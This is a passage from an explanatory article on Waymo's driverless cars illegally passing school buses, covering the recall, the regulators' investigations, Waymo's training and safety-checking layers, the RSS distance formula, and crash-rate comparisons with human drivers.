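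Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while investigating an increase in how often cars passed school buses. The company installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17, and filed the recall on December 10. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to this behaviour.

In late November, the Austin school district (Austin ISD) told Waymo that it had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. Five of them happened after Waymo had assured the district, in a letter of November 5, that the updates were in place. Since the installation took until November 17, some of the cars involved may not have had the fix yet.

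This can't explain the violations in January. The district's count had reached 24 by the middle of that month, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Five more violations in about eight weeks, including the winter holidays, suggest that the fix helped but didn't fully solve the problem.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't enforce rules, looked closely at one of these cases. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes what happened in Austin on January 12:

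1. A Waymo car without passengers was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students.
2. The car contacted a remote assistant and asked whether this was a school bus with active signals.
3. The assistant, who was in Michigan, wrongly answered "No".
4. The car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

The cause here was at least partly different from the one in the recall report. The car had stopped and asked a human for help, and the human gave the wrong answer. Asking a human is a common way to handle uncertain situations, but it adds another component that can fail. Five other vehicles also passed the same bus, so human drivers break this rule too.

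On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The agency says most of the incidents it identified happened after the fix, but opening a query does not mean it has found that the fix failed. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, in The Straits Times, reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. However, a vehicle can commit a violation without being cited, and schools were closed for part of that time.

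The regulator's statement doesn't show that the rate of violations stayed the same. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, much less than the period after the fix. If there had been 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 25 in the ten months after, most would have come after it, even though the monthly rate would have fallen by three quarters. The real numbers are unknown because the total count in NHTSA's filing is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

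### What Waymo discloses about training

Neither Waymo nor the regulators attribute the school-bus problem to imitation learning or reinforcement learning. The recall report mentions a feature for priority vehicles and a new prediction method, but doesn't say whether either was learned or hand-written. The case is therefore not a known failure of a training method or a known example of reward hacking.

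Waymo describes in general terms how it trains the system that plans the car's path. It says it first trains large "teacher" models, then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour, because the teachers are too big to run in the car. It also trains the planner by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Waymo uses a separate model, the Critic, to look for poor driving in real trips, and generates better alternatives to use as training data. The company used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers, but now has far more recordings of its cars driving themselves.

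The post doesn't give the reward terms, their weights or the balance between imitation and reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't check this planner's reward for loopholes as Knox and colleagues did with published reward functions.

The school-bus case illustrates the limits of testing. Waymo tests each release before using it, but this fault came to light only through driving on public roads. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that, according to Waymo's chief safety officer, the cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters every week. By the rule of three, it takes 3,000 encounters without a violation to show that fewer than one in 1,000 goes wrong. At a rate of one in 1,000, a fleet with 3,000 encounters a week could still have three violations a week.

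### A separate layer that checks the policy

If nobody can prove that the policy is safe, engineers can put a simpler program between the policy and the controls that replaces dangerous actions with safe ones. They then only need to prove that this program is safe, however large the policy's network is.

The best-known set of rules for such a program is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS defines a safe distance in every direction and a proper response for when the distance becomes too short. For a car that follows another, the safe distance is

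$$d = v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2\,b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,B},$$

or zero if the result is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at $a$ during the response time and then brakes at only $b$, while the front car brakes as hard as it can, at $B$.

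If both cars drive at 50 km/h, with $\rho = 0.5$ seconds, $a = 2$, $b = 4$ and $B = 8$ metres per second squared, the safe distance is about 23 metres. A rear car that keeps this distance and brakes as required can't hit the front car, whatever action its policy would have output.

The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. If worn brakes reduce $b$ to 3, the car needs 32 metres, so 23 metres is no longer enough. The rule also needs correct positions and speeds, and it can't protect the car from an obstacle that the car's sensors miss. It assumes limits on what others do, too. A car that suddenly swerves into the gap can still cause a crash, although under RSS the rear car would not be at fault. Very cautious values make the assumptions safer, but then the car leaves such large gaps that other drivers keep moving into them.

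RSS also doesn't cover every traffic law. A car can keep every RSS distance while driving slowly past a school bus with its stop arm out. The hybrid planner in BehaviorBench is similarly limited because its check assumes that other vehicles keep their current velocity.

Waymo writes in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that its own checking layer compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop". Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, explains in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that Waymo uses this layer because even the best AI models still hallucinate.

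But Waymo also describes the checker as AI-based and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. Any learned part of the checker has the same four limits as the policy. The checker can still make failures much rarer. If the planner proposes an illegal path once in 10,000 encounters, the checker misses one illegal path in 100, and their mistakes are independent, an illegal path gets past the checker in only one encounter in a million.

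The planner and the checker may not fail independently. Waymo's 2025 post says that the same part of its model generates both the car's path and the signals for checking it. If that part fails to recognise a bus's stop arm, the planner may propose driving on and the checker may not detect the error. Both would then fail together, and the failure rate could again be close to one in 10,000. Neither post mentions school buses or explains why the checking layer, if it was running at the time, let the cars pass them.

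### Human drivers offer no guarantee either

Nobody can prove that a human driver will always stop for a school bus, yet society lets humans drive. A developer can therefore argue that a self-driving car only has to be safer than the drivers it replaces. On this standard, Waymo's results are very good. The latest figures from Waymo compare its cars with human drivers over the same distance and in the same areas:

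| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The figures count all crashes, regardless of fault. The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 48% for rear-end crashes to 97% for single-vehicle crashes. The smaller reduction for rear-end crashes makes sense, because even a perfect driver can't always avoid being hit from behind.

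Waymo produced these numbers itself, and the comparison requires several corrections, including raising the human injury rate because about a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, and adjusting for the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive. The human figures leave out freeways, and the cities get no significant snow, so the results don't apply to freeway driving or driving in snow. Waymo publishes its data and methods, and has published several of the underlying studies in peer-reviewed journals.

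The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, published its own comparison, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers reviewed the crash reports and counted only those crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

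The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The study depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes people would report. Still, its figure for injury crashes is close to Waymo's own, which makes a large error in Waymo's calculation less likely.

IIHS is more critical of the data available for other companies. Those companies have to report crashes to the federal government but not the miles they drive, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. IIHS concludes that the current system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

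Some critics also argue that the results mainly show how well modern sensors and automatic braking work, because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Waymo agrees that a comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be useful, but nobody records how many miles such drivers cover. The average driver is the right comparison for a city that wants fewer injuries, but the benefit may be smaller than 82% for a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and an alert driver in a new car.

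Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, warns in the same article that overall figures can distract from unusual failures and minor incidents. For example, Waymo's cars can have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and still repeatedly break a school-bus rule that protects children. None of these violations caused a collision, so they don't appear in the crash statistics.

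A software fault can also affect a whole fleet, whereas a driver who misunderstands the school-bus law endangers people near one car. The August 2025 release put the same fault in about 3,000 cars. However, an update can correct all of them within two weeks if the engineers have found the whole cause.
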